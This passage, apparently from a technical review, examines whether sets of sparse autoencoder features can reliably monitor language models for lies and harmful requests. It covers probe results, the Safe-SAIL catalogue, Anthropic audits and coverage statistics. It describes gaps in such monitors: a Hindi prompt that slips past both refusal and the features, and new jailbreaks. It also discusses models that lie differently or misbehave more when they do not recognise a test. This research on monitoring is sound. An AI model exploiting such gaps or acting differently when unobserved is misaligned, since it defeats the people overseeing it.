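The labels may be poor guides to a dictionary that still contains the features needed to detect lies. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared probes trained on layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, using either the dense activations or all 131,072 features of a Gemma Scope SAE. They trained the probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of lie from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by open models.

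They also estimated how well a probe could do with the right kind of training examples. For each test set, they appended the question "Was your last response deceptive?" with the answer "No", trained a probe on half of the resulting activations, and tested it on the other half. The table gives the AUROC of the ordinary linear probe, then this estimated ceiling.

| What the model lies about | Dense probe | SAE probe | Dense ceiling | SAE ceiling |
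|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| The answer to a question about hazardous knowledge | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Neither probe beat chance on the last three kinds, except the dense probe on gender, which scored 0.51. On the last kind, the SAE probe ranked a random lie below a random honest answer 69% of the time. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that features help somewhat with lies told in harmful contexts, but in the last two rows features raised no probe type's AUROC by more than 0.01, and in the last row every type did worse with them.

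The ceilings are nearly the same for both representations, so missing information in the dictionary probably doesn't explain the poor results. What the probes learned from one kind of lie didn't carry over to another. For harmful requests, by contrast, the SAE's reconstruction seemed to have lost some information. The deception ceilings are optimistic, since a probe trained and tested on one dataset can learn that dataset's quirks, and they come from different tokens than the main results.

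The type of lie used for training also mattered. In a separate test on dense activations from Mistral Small, the researchers trained probes on one type of lie at a time. The best type changed with the test set and the layer, and a mixture of all the types was never best. A single linear probe must use one set of weights for every kind of lie, while a family under the any-member rule could include separate features for fabrications and for denials of knowledge. But this study didn't test such a family, and someone would still have to find a feature for each kind of lie.

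### Cataloguing 1,758 safety features

In *Safe-SAIL*, a larger project, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set out to catalogue the safety features of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in four domains, which they call pornography, politics, violence and terror. They started from categories of harmful content and recorded each feature's precision and recall before labelling it.

They began with 10,000 pairs of queries. A language model rewrote each harmful query to remove one concept while changing as little else as possible. In one pair, the description of a shooting game changes "terrorist organizations" to "enemy forces". For each feature, the team then measured how often it fired on the original but not on the rewritten version:

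$$\text{freq}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{C,i}\,(1 - Q_{D,i})$$

Here $Q_{C,i}$ is 1 if feature $k$ fires on the original query of pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $Q_{D,i}$ is the same for the rewritten query. Labelling every feature of every SAE would take too many resources, so Weng and colleagues first used this measure to choose among SAEs, counting the features in each with a frequency above 0.25. The table shows their layer 17 results for SAEs that read either the output of the layer's MLP (its feed-forward block) or the full activation after it.

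| Activations | $K$ | Features above 0.25 | Safety features found | Average label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 20 | 130 | 366 | 0.37 |
| MLP output | 200 | 406 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
| Full activation | 200 | 120 | 505 | 0.34 |
| MLP output | 500 | 215 | 775 | 0.31 |
| MLP output | 1,000 | 25 | 264 | 0.38 |
| MLP output | 2,000 | 3 | 0 | – |

The quick count predicted the ranking well, with only one pair of SAEs out of order. Some of that agreement is expected because the later filter also uses paired queries. The SAE in the last row, with $K = 2{,}000$, had by far the lowest reconstruction error but contained no features that passed the filter, so an SAE chosen for accurate reconstruction could be the worst choice for this purpose.

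To pass, a feature needed a precision above 0.75 and a recall above 0.2 on a benchmark of more than 70 risk categories. Precision is the share of the feature's firings that fall on the original harmful queries rather than their harmless rewrites. A feature that fires on 30 of 100 originals and 5 of their 100 rewrites has a precision of 30/35, or 0.86, and a recall of 0.30, so it passes. If it fired at the same rates on ordinary traffic with 100 harmful queries per million harmless ones, it would catch 30 harmful queries and raise 50,000 false alarms. Ordinary queries are mostly less similar to harmful ones than these rewrites are, so the real number of false alarms should be lower, but paired data can't show by how much.

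The recall threshold is low because each feature is expected to cover one narrow part of a domain. It still excludes very narrow features, such as any that have absorbed a small part of a safety concept, as the "short" feature absorbed part of "starts with S".

### How Safe-SAIL scored its labels

Weng and colleagues improved on the usual labelling method by drawing examples from several levels of activation, not just the strongest. They gave these examples to a large reasoning model to describe. Of the three models they compared, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the best labels.

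To score a label, the team gave it to a second model along with new text and asked where the feature would fire. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual activations. Predicting a value for every token requires the model to generate a lot of text, so the team split each query into eight segments and asked only whether the feature fired in each. This reduced the generated text by about 55%, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.8 with the token-by-token ones. The team also had people predict activations for 200 randomly chosen features as a reference.

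The scores are modest, averaging 0.29 for the SAE with the most safety features. At that score, the predictions account for only about 9% of the variance in a feature's activations. The researchers consider labels that score above 0.2 interpretable to people, and 80% of DeepSeek-R1's labels did. Such a label may give a fair idea of the feature's subject but still be a poor guide to which texts activate it.

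### Whether the catalogue covers its domains

All of these measures assess features one at a time. Someone building a monitor needs to know the share of harmful queries on which at least one of the 1,758 features fires, and none of these measures provides that. The number of features can't substitute for it, because many features could fire on the same queries. This could be largely true of the catalogue's 309 pornography features, which are drawn from five layers.

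Two of the project's case studies show why this matters. In the first, Weng and colleagues asked the model about the main function of 20 pornographic websites and tracked three features that usually responded to such addresses. The model confidently classified OnlyFans as an adult site, but the three features barely fired on it. The researchers suggest that other, unobserved features may have carried the information, or that the model only weakly associates the site with explicit content.

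In the second case, the model refused an English prompt about child sexual exploitation but gave a harmful answer to the Hindi version. Three features for sexual exploitation and trafficking had activations of 0.62, 0.47 and 0.42 on the English prompt, and 0, 0.18 and 0.34 on the Hindi one. A monitor that used only the first feature would have missed the Hindi prompt, while one that flagged any of the three above 0.3 would have caught it through the third. This is only one prompt, but it illustrates the benefit of a family. It also points to a risk that features may weaken when the model fails to recognise harm, so the monitor can fail on the same inputs as the model's own safeguards.

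A developor could measure this directly with Weng and colleagues' paired queries by counting the originals on which any catalogued feature fires, then doing the same for the rewritten versions. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did a similar calculation for vision models, using photographs in which people had marked attributes such as a bird's belly pattern. For each attribute, they picked the feature that best matched the human annotations, set aside the photographs it caught, and picked the feature that best matched the rest. They continued until the group had three features or its F1 stopped improving. They applied the any-member rule to each group.

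These small groups matched the annotations better than the best single feature did, but much less well than a linear probe. Klotz and colleagues also found that an SAE with random weights scored higher as its dictionary grew, because there were more features to choose from, so they subtracted that score from the result. They also edited photographs to change one attribute and tested whether the matching group switched on or off. For Top-K SAEs on bird photographs, agreement with the annotations kept rising up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. A large dictionary can provide features that happen to fire on the right examples without representing the attribute.

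### Feature sets in model audits

AI companies also use groups of labelled features to examine their own models before release. The white-box section of Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers how internal representations changed during training and what happened when researchers suppressed the representations of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarises the finding that features related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", fired more often as post-training went on. The researchers identified the set partly by its labels and partly by this increase, then steered the model along these features.

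The main check on the set was whether suppressing it changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic measured this in honeypot scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer simulated audits. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a later commentary, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8% when the researchers subtracted evaluation awareness. If that figure is right, the set included something that affected the model's conduct, but it may still have been incomplete. If other features also represented the test, the model may have remained partly aware of it, and 8% could underestimate how often it misbehaves when it believes nobody is testing it. Steering can also degrade a model's behaviour in other ways, which could inflate the figure.

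*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods, describes an SAE about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview. To find features that influenced a particular output, the researchers calculated how sensitive the output was to each one. The features' labels included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, reports that the team again looked for evaluation awareness the model hadn't put into words, and studied the effect of suppressing it. Choosing features by their influence on an output suits an investigation of a suspicious transcript, because it identifies what was active in that case. It won't find a feature that matters only in another kind of misconduct until someone has a transcript of that misconduct.

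Anthropic has also tried a method that doesn't require auditors to guess which feature labels to search for. Its interpretability publication, the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a pair of language models called an NLA. One model describes an activation in words, and the other is trained to rebuild the activation from that description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. But training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out deception doesn't prove there was none.

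Audits like these rarely have a known answer to check against. Anthropic's *Auditing Hidden Objectives* is an exception. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and had four teams investigate it without telling them the goal. SAEs were among the available tools. With such a model, researchers could collect many responses that served the hidden goal and count how many activated a chosen family. This would measure the family's coverage of at least one kind of deception.

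## Testing for missing members: the boroughs of London in Claude 3 Sonnet

A model with a planted goal gives auditors one known answer to check a family of features against. Some everyday concepts have a complete list of members to check against. London has 32 boroughs, so a researcher can count how many of them have a feature. Templeton and colleagues did this in 2024 for Claude 3 Sonnet, using their three dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

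### A feature for each borough

For each item on a list, the researchers gave the model a short prompt naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and found the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. They had Claude 3 Sonnet explain what each feature fires on. A person then judged whether any explanation identified the item, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the feature. An explanation that gave Feynman only as an example of a mid-century physicist would fail, but one with the words "especially Richard Feynman" would barely pass.

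Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs when asked and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19 of the 32, in the largest dictionary. Larger dictionaries covered more concepts, so the researchers expect that even larger ones could supply some of the missing features.

The 60% figure is rough because a borough counts as missing if its feature ranks sixth, but passes if a feature represents only part of it. Passing shows that a feature exists, but not that it fires on every text about the borough.

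A monitor for London wouldn't necessarily miss the other 13 boroughs, because a broad London feature might fire on all of them. Several features can also identify something in combination. In Templeton and colleagues' example, a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The any-member rule can't use such a pair, because it would also flag Chicago and Albany. A trained weighted sum can, if its threshold is high enough to require both features to fire.

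A share such as 60% also needs a baseline. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a similar count on SAEs trained on a satellite data model's vectors, each representing a 10-metre square of land. They took 159 classes, such as cropland and tree cover, from published maps. They counted a class as covered if at least one feature separated it from other land with an AUROC of 0.60 or more, either by firing on it or by staying inactive on it.

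| Representation | Classes covered, out of 159 |
|---|---|
| Entries of the raw vector | 151 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 146 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 140 |
| SAE with a trained encoder but random decoder directions | 129 |
| Untrained random dictionary | 120 |
| SAE with ReLU and a sparsity penalty | 111 |

An SAE that had learned no decoder directions still covered 81% of the classes. Each result comes from a single training run, and 0.60 is a lenient threshold. The borough test is much harder to pass by luck, because a person has to recognise the borough in the explanation. Still, anyone who counts features against a list should run the same count on a random dictionary.

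### Frequency and dictionary size

To find out which concepts have features, Templeton and colleagues repeated the test on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 items in each category. They chose items with an unambiguous one-word name and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. The count for the element lead is too high because the word has other meanings. Common elements almost always had a feature, and rare ones didn't.

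The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a feature was about the same in all four categories. It depended on the number of live features, since many features in a large dictionary never fire. The researchers counted a feature as dead if it didn't fire once in 10 million tokens. An item reached an even chance at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features, which gives these approximate thresholds:

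| Dictionary size | Dead features | Live features | Even chance of a feature at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but captures concepts only about 11 times rarer, because so many of its features are dead. By the same rule, capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features.

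Training such a dictionary would take an enormous amount of computation. The computation needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the amount of data, and Templeton and colleagues expect the data to grow in proportion to the features. Going from 12 million live features to a billion, about 83 times as many, would then take about 83 times as much data and roughly 7,000 times the computation. They think finding every feature in every layer would take much more computation than training the language model itself, and conclude that the field needs far more efficient methods.

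A developer could use the frequency rule to estimate which members of a safety family are probably missing. If one kind of attack appears once in 100 million tokens of the SAE's training text, a dictionary with 12 million live features probably has no feature for it. But the rule is based on single words, which are easy to count, and no word reliably marks a plan to deceive someone. The training text also contained no chat-formatted conversations between Claude and users, so behaviour that occurs only in those conversations would rarely or never appear in it.

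### Training a dictionary on one subject

Claude 3 Sonnet and its SAEs were trained on similar mixtures of text, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model's training data or the SAEs' determined which concepts got a feature. If the SAEs' data matter, training on specialist text could capture rare concepts with fewer features. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens of web text might appear once in 10,000 tokens of a specialist collection, so a dictionary trained on that collection might need only about 10,000 live features to include it.

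Researchers compared three versions of this idea on Gemma 2B, a small open model, using textbooks on school and college subjects. Each subject had between 1 and 10 million tokens. They began with a general SAE trained on web text and then tried the following:

- continuing to train the general SAE on the textbooks;
- training a new, small SAE on the textbooks alone;
- training a small SAE to rebuild the general SAE's error on the textbooks, so that it had to learn only what the general SAE had left out.

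The first two methods preserved the model's predictions slightly better, but continued training barely changed the general SAE's encoder, so its features fired on the same texts as before and would have added nothing to a family. The SAE trained on the error found features that were rarer in web text and less like the existing ones. Two judges, who didn't know which SAE a feature came from, rated these features as more specific to the subject than those of the SAE trained on textbooks alone. One of its mathematics features fired on discussions of associativity but never on a large sample of web text.

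The language model was the same throughout, so these rarer features must have come from the change in the SAE's training. Nobody ran this comparison on weapons or cyberattacks, though the researchers expect similar results there. In related work, Bricken and colleagues added biology text to their SAE's training data.

A specialist dictionary can still learn only what its collection contains. Chemistry textbooks would supply many examples of the proper names of toxic compounds but few of the slang people use for them online. A developer who switches to a specialist dictionary therefore has to check both the collection and the dictionary for gaps.

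### Adding features until the score levels off

Nobody can write down every kind of harmful request, so a borough-style count isn't possible for that concept. Developers often add features to a family until detection stops improving. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, gives an explicit version of this rule for an image generator called SDXL-Turbo. For a concept such as birds, he marks the parts of each generated image that show a bird and ranks the SAE's features by how much more of the total activation they account for there than on other objects. He trains linear classifiers on the top $k$ features and chooses

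$$k^* = \min\{\,k \le 64 : \text{acc}(\text{top } k) \ge 0.95 \times \text{acc}(\text{all features})\,\}$$

Here acc is the accuracy on held-out images. If no $k$ up to 64 reaches the target, the rule uses 64.

Comparing a monitor with a classifier on all the dictionary's features can't reveal what the dictionary lacks. Suppose a monitor for the boroughs uses one feature for each borough that has one, and nothing else in the dictionary identifies the other 13. Its coverage rises to 60% and then stays flat however many features the developer adds. A complete family's curve also levels off, and the classifier on the whole dictionary stops at the same 60%. A dense probe on the full activation could reveal the gap, as one did in the DeepMind study.

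The result also depends on the mix of test cases. If the classifier on all features is right 99% of the time, the target is about 94%, so the smaller family may make mistakes on roughly another 5% of cases. The table shows what this allows if all the extra mistakes are misses:

| Share of test cases that contain the concept | Extra instances the family can miss and still pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 10% |
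| 10% | about 50% |
| 5% | all of them |

In the last row, a monitor that never fires passes because it is right 95% of the time. A developer would do better to measure coverage at a fixed false-alarm rate. Even then, the score can level off before the family includes features for rare kinds of instance, as happened with the "short" feature. Baker's rule set $k$ using 25 images per concept, only five of which were held out.

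Baker's results for one concept show how a set can pass a rule like this and still miss much of the concept. He tested each set by using it to remove the concept from new images. The score averages the share of target images in which a classifier no longer recognises the concept and the share of other images in which it still recognises the right object, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. For humans, Baker's set scored 0.51, while SAeUron, an older method that chooses the number of features by generating images and checking the result, scored between 0.87 and 0.91. Baker's sets did far better on most of the 20 concepts, with an average of 0.83 or 0.91 depending on how he chose the strength of the edit.

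Like steering, this gives only indirect evidence about monitoring, because later parts of the network can restore what the edit removes. But if another selection of features from the same dictionary removes most of the people, a developer has good reason to look for features outside the first set.

### Counting how widely a concept is spread

Another approach estimates how many features a concept takes up before anyone chooses a family. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, average each feature's activation over all the inputs that contain concept $c$, then divide by the total so that the shares $B_{c,k}$ add up to 1. The effective number of features is

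$$\text{EffFeat}(c) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k B_{c,k} \ln B_{c,k}\Big)$$

If ten features have equal shares, the result is 10. If three have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, it is about 2.8.

Yang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with questions about six facts in fictional biographies, such as a person's university or city of birth. In an ordinary SAE, each of the six concepts had an effective number in the hundreds or thousands. When they continued training the SAE with labels that tied each concept to one reserved feature, the number fell to about 1. That drop is partly built in because, according to their formula, the second figure covers only the six reserved features and so could never exceed 6.

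A very high effective number suggests that a family of five or ten features may leave out a lot, but a low one doesn't show that a small family is complete. If one feature has 90% of the activation and ten others have 1% each, the effective number is 1.7, even though each of those ten might be the only feature that fires on some rare kind of instance. The number can also be too high, because it includes features that fire on nearly any question, and it can't include features that the dictionary never learned.

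### Holding out whole kinds of instance

In an ordinary test, the developer sets aside some labelled instances at random, so every kind of instance in the test also appears in the data used to build the family. A more demanding test holds out whole kinds. A developer with ten kinds of harmful request could build the family from nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat this for each kind.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on wording. They trained on two phrasings of each question and tested on two others with different key words, such as "alma mater" instead of "university". On new questions with familiar phrasing, the right reserved feature was always the most active of the six. With the new phrasing, it was the most active 91% of the time. They also tried freer paraphrases written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but excluded them because many were too indirect for GPT-2 to answer. This was reasonable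 for studying features, since a failure could have come from GPT-2 rather than the features, but it also removed the most unusual wording from the test.

The satellite SAEs show how a family can depend on where its labels came from. Benson and colleagues identified three features that fire mainly on woody vegetation. Of the areas where the first feature is most strongly active, 80% have a tropical rainforest climate. For the second, 91% have a subarctic or continental climate. The third is most active in drier regions. Someone with labelled forests only from Scandinavia would probably find just the second feature, and test images from Scandinavia would not reveal the others. Benson and colleagues caution that the features may track regions rather than types of vegetation, but in either case the family would miss forests elsewhere.

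Each held-out kind counts as roughly one observation, however many instances it contains. If a family detects ten held-out kinds, that is only weak evidence that it would detect an eleventh. Even if the ten were a random sample of all kinds, the 95% upper limit on the share of kinds that the family misses would be 26%. In practice, the ten are kinds that someone thought of, which are probably easier to detect than the rest.

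### Cases that a dense probe catches and the family misses

A developer can also look for missing members by running the family and a dense probe on the same large body of text and reading the passages that only the probe flags. Some of these will be false positives. For the passages that do contain the concept, the developer can check whether any feature outside the family fires on them more often than on ordinary text. Any such feature is a candidate for the family. If there are none, the information may be in the SAE's error.

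Chanin and colleagues found the "short" feature this way. Unlike checking whether a score levels off, this method examines individual cases, so it can find a missing feature even if that feature accounts for very few instances.

Baker uses a dense probe differently, to check whether an edit has removed a concept. He applies the edit to the activations and requires that the probe then detect the concept in at most 5% of the places where it did before. Because the probe reads the full activation, it can detect the concept from features outside the chosen set.

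This could be a good completeness test, but only if the developer sets the family's activations to exactly zero. Baker's method may push them below zero until the probe stops detecting the concept. Suppose the probe fires above a score of 1, the family contributes 2, and other features contribute 3. With the family at zero, the score is 3 and the probe still fires, which shows that the family is missing members. If the edit pushes the family's contribution down to −2.5, the score falls to 0.5 and the check passes, even though the other features still contribute 3.

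The dense probe also misses some cases, since it too learns from labelled examples. If those examples contain no requests in Hindi, both the probe and the family may miss such requests, and comparing the two would not reveal the gap. The family therefore misses at least as many cases as the probe alone catches. Training the SAE several times gives a different kind of estimate, because features that appear in only some runs suggest that others remain unfound.

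### What 300 instances without a miss can show

Suppose a developer has finished building a family, collects 300 new instances of the concept, and finds that the monitor fires on all of them. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the instances are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is $(1-p)^{300}$. For $p = 0.01$, this is 4.9%. The developer can find the 95% upper limit by setting the chance to 5%:

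$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

With no misses in 300 instances, the miss rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. For $n$ instances with no misses, the limit is close to $3/n$, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 instances and 0.01% about 30,000. A single miss among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The instances have to be independent. If a language model wrote the 300 by rewording 30 original requests ten times each, they may give little more information than 30 instances would, and the limit is then close to 10%. They also have to be instances that the developer hasn't already used to improve the monitor. A developer who finds four misses, adds features to catch them and runs the same 300 again will see no misses, but that result doesn't support the 1% limit. The developer also has to measure the false-alarm rate separately,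 on the same monitor with the same thresholds, because a monitor that fires on every input would also have no misses.

Even a valid limit of 1% applies only to the average miss rate across all instances. If one kind of instance makes up 0.5% of the total, there is a 22% chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of it. The monitor could miss every instance of that kind and still have a total miss rate below 1%.

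### New kinds of instance and models that notice a test

The calculation applies only to instances drawn in the same way as the 300. Suppose that after release, 5% of harmful requests use a new jailbreak that the monitor never detects. The overall miss rate is then at least 5%, and almost 6% if the monitor also misses 1% of the rest. Once people who want to avoid the monitor learn that one kind of request gets through, they will use it more often, and a kind that was 0.5% of the test population could become most of the harmful requests the system receives.

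A developer might try to recognise new kinds by how far their activations lie from those of the tested instances. Benson and colleagues tried a version of this with models that predict tree height or ground elevation from satellite data. They held out regions and climates in 88 ways and checked whether predictions were worse for places further from the training data. For tree height, distances measured in SAE features usually tracked the errors better than distances in the raw vectors, but for elevation they didn't. An untrained random dictionary helped just as much with tree height on one of the two kinds of satellite data.

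They also explain that distance can detect unusual inputs, but not familiar inputs whose relation to the right answer has changed. For example, if people start using an ordinary word as code for a drug, their requests may look very similar to harmless ones the developer has already tested.

Deception adds a further difficulty, because the model itself produces the instances. To collect 300 lies, a developer has to put the model in situations where it lies, often by telling it to. If the model recognises these situations as tests, it may lie differently from how it would in real use, or not lie at all. The 300 cases then come from a different population than the lies that matter. Collecting 300,000 would lower the limit to 0.001% for lies told in tests but would provide no limit for lies told in real use.

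Templeton and colleagues hoped that interpretability could help with this problem by showing whether a model that seems safe in training will also be safe in use. They say this would require findings about features to hold on data unlike the data that produced them. In one of their encouraging examples, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also fired on pictures of the bridge, even though their SAEs were trained only on text. But the model had no reason to represent a landmark differently during a test.

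A developer could try to make test cases more like real use by suppressing the features that represent being tested, as Anthropic did in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But that family of features may have missing members too.

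## Whether a family survives retraining and rewording

Training the same SAE twice produces different dictionaries, even when only the seed, which sets the random starting weights, changes. A family drawn from one dictionary may therefore have no exact counterpart in the other, and a feature that appears only in the second dictionary could be a missing member of the first family. Even within a single dictionary, the features that fire on a request may stop firing when the request is reworded.

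### How many features two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two Top-K SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160m, using the same text in the same order. They matched features one-to-one between the two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features met this standard, and only 30% did for SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

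Two runs agreed less when the dictionary was larger or more features were active at once, and more when training lasted longer. SAEs with a sparsity penalty agreed more than Top-K SAEs. Some unshared features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature matched to it in the other run fired on fragments of longer words. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement between two of those dictionaries may partly reflect their shared starting weights.

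Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 Top-K SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to see how often each feature reappeared across runs, comparing only decoder directions. About 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% had a match in 5% or fewer. Features that rarely reappeared fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable features. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but the share levelled off at about 8%.

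A developer could respond by keeping only features that recur in nearly every run. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries from such features, and after brief further training the dictionaries reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. But this filter would tend to remove features that fire rarely, and a family that monitors for a rare kind of harm may depend on those features.

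### Massive activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that in seven of ten language models, the features that matter most to the model's predictions recur least reliably, the reverse of what one would expect. It traced this to a few enormous values that appear in the activations at certain tokens. These values can cause most of the variance in a middle layer to lie along one direction, $v$.

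A Top-K SAE can rebuild that direction in endless ways. Let $v$ have length 1, let $u$ be any unit vector at right angles to it, and consider two features with the decoder directions

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

If both features in a pair have activation $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is exactly $a\,v$. This holds for any $u$ and any $\theta$ below 90 degrees. A Top-K SAE limits how many features fire but not how strongly, so nothing in the training rule favours one pair over another, and different runs can settle on different pairs. Removing one feature of a pair leaves the other's $u$ part uncancelled, which disrupts the model and makes the removed feature look important. A sparsity penalty discourages such pairs because their total activation, $a/\cos\theta$, is lowest when $\theta$ is zero.

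The proposed fix, called bypass, subtracts the component along $v$ before training the SAE and adds it back to the SAE's output. In the study, a feature counts as shared if its decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with that of any feature from another run, and several features can have the same match. The table gives the percentage shared among the 50 features whose removal hurts the model most, and among all features that fire regularly.

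| Model | Top 50, ordinary | Top 50, bypass | All features, ordinary | All features, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 73.0 | 46.6 | 44.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0 | 92.0 | 62.9 | 58.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.0 | 99.5 | 47.8 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 94.5 | 66.2 | 68.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.0 | 93.5 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.0 | 94.5 | 58.1 | 60.6 |

The other four models were Llama 3.1 70B and three more sizes of Pythia. Across the seven affected models, bypass raised sharing in the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Sharing across the whole dictionary changed much less, and even with bypass a third or more of the features had no match in another run. Bypass therefore helps a developer who picks members by their effect on the model, but most of the disagreement between runs remains. For an existing SAE, leaving out features whose squared cosine with $v$ is 0.01 or more works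 about as well and requires no retraining.

Paulo and Belrose compared only single features, as do the main results of the study on massive activations. Its appendices come closer to testing groups. In one experiment, the researchers chose five features that could switch a model's preference between "is" and "are", replaced each with its nearest match from another run, and repeated the edit. With bypass on Pythia-1.4B, the edit worked 37.5% of the time before the replacement and 37.2% after it. But a single feature had already achieved 37.5%, so the result gives almost no information about the other four.

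Another appendix reports on classifiers trained on 20 features from each of five runs, but gives only their average accuracy. Two runs could have the same accuracy while making different mistakes. Neither study tested whether a family for one concept fires on the same texts as its counterpart from another run.

### Comparing SAEs with random baselines

If an SAE found the parts a model builds its activations from, a developer could treat a family as a list of the parts that represent the concept. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs find such parts, using artificial data whose parts they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each input from about 20 of them. They trained four types of SAE on this data, each with 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time.

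In the more realistic version of the data, some true features appeared in about 6% of inputs and others in only three per million. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the Top-K SAE recovered 43%. The features they recovered were almost all among the most frequent.

An SAE can miss so many of the true features in the test and still reconstruct well because some features are much more common than others. The most common 9% account for about 59% of all feature activations. Frequency isn't the whole explanation, though. When every true feature was equally common, the Top-K SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while the BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200.

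Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions in which some part stayed random:

- a frozen decoder, with random decoder directions that never change;
- a frozen encoder, with random encoder vectors, so that training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

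On Gemma 2 2B, the baselines came close to the trained SAEs on how well labels predicted firing (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on sparse probing (0.69 compared with 0.72). They matched the SAEs at editing facts in the model (0.73 compared with 0.72). The gap was somewhat larger for reconstruction (0.79 compared with 0.85).

Each of these baselines still trains part of the SAE, so they are less random than they sound. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each feature should fire. A soft-frozen direction that starts at right angles to a useful one can turn until their cosine is 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The comparison still shows that a convincing label and a good probing score are weak evidence that a feature is one of the model's own parts, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs learn nothing.

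Stability across training runs may be better evidence than label scores that SAE features reflect something the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred from run to run, but the labels of these SAEs' features could still score well.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that models do have basic parts. On their account, an SAE with suitable sparsity finds the parts most common in its training data, and a larger SAE keeps those and adds rarer ones. They tested this on two models that turn each text into a single vector. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features.

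On either view, a dictionary is likely to lack rare parts, so a developer can't argue that a family covers a concept on the grounds that it includes every part of the model that represents the concept. The family may still work as a monitor, because a feature can fire on the right texts whether or not the model uses it as a unit. But the developer has to use labelled instances to show coverage.

### How an added adjective changes the active features

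Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, studied the whole set of features that fire on a word. They first compared the sets for two words by Jaccard similarity, computed here on features instead of tokens. In most categories, the similarities barely correlated with people's ratings of how typical a member is of its category. For example, people rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, so "bird" should share more features with "robin" than with "penguin" if the sets reflected meaning as people see it.

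They then made small, controlled changes of meaning. They started with a sentence such as "This is a shovel" and added between one and five compatible adjectives, as in "This is a yellow shovel". They did this for 200 nouns and compared the features active on the noun itself. If $F_0$ is the set for the plain noun and $F_k$ the set after $k$ adjectives, the share of features lost is

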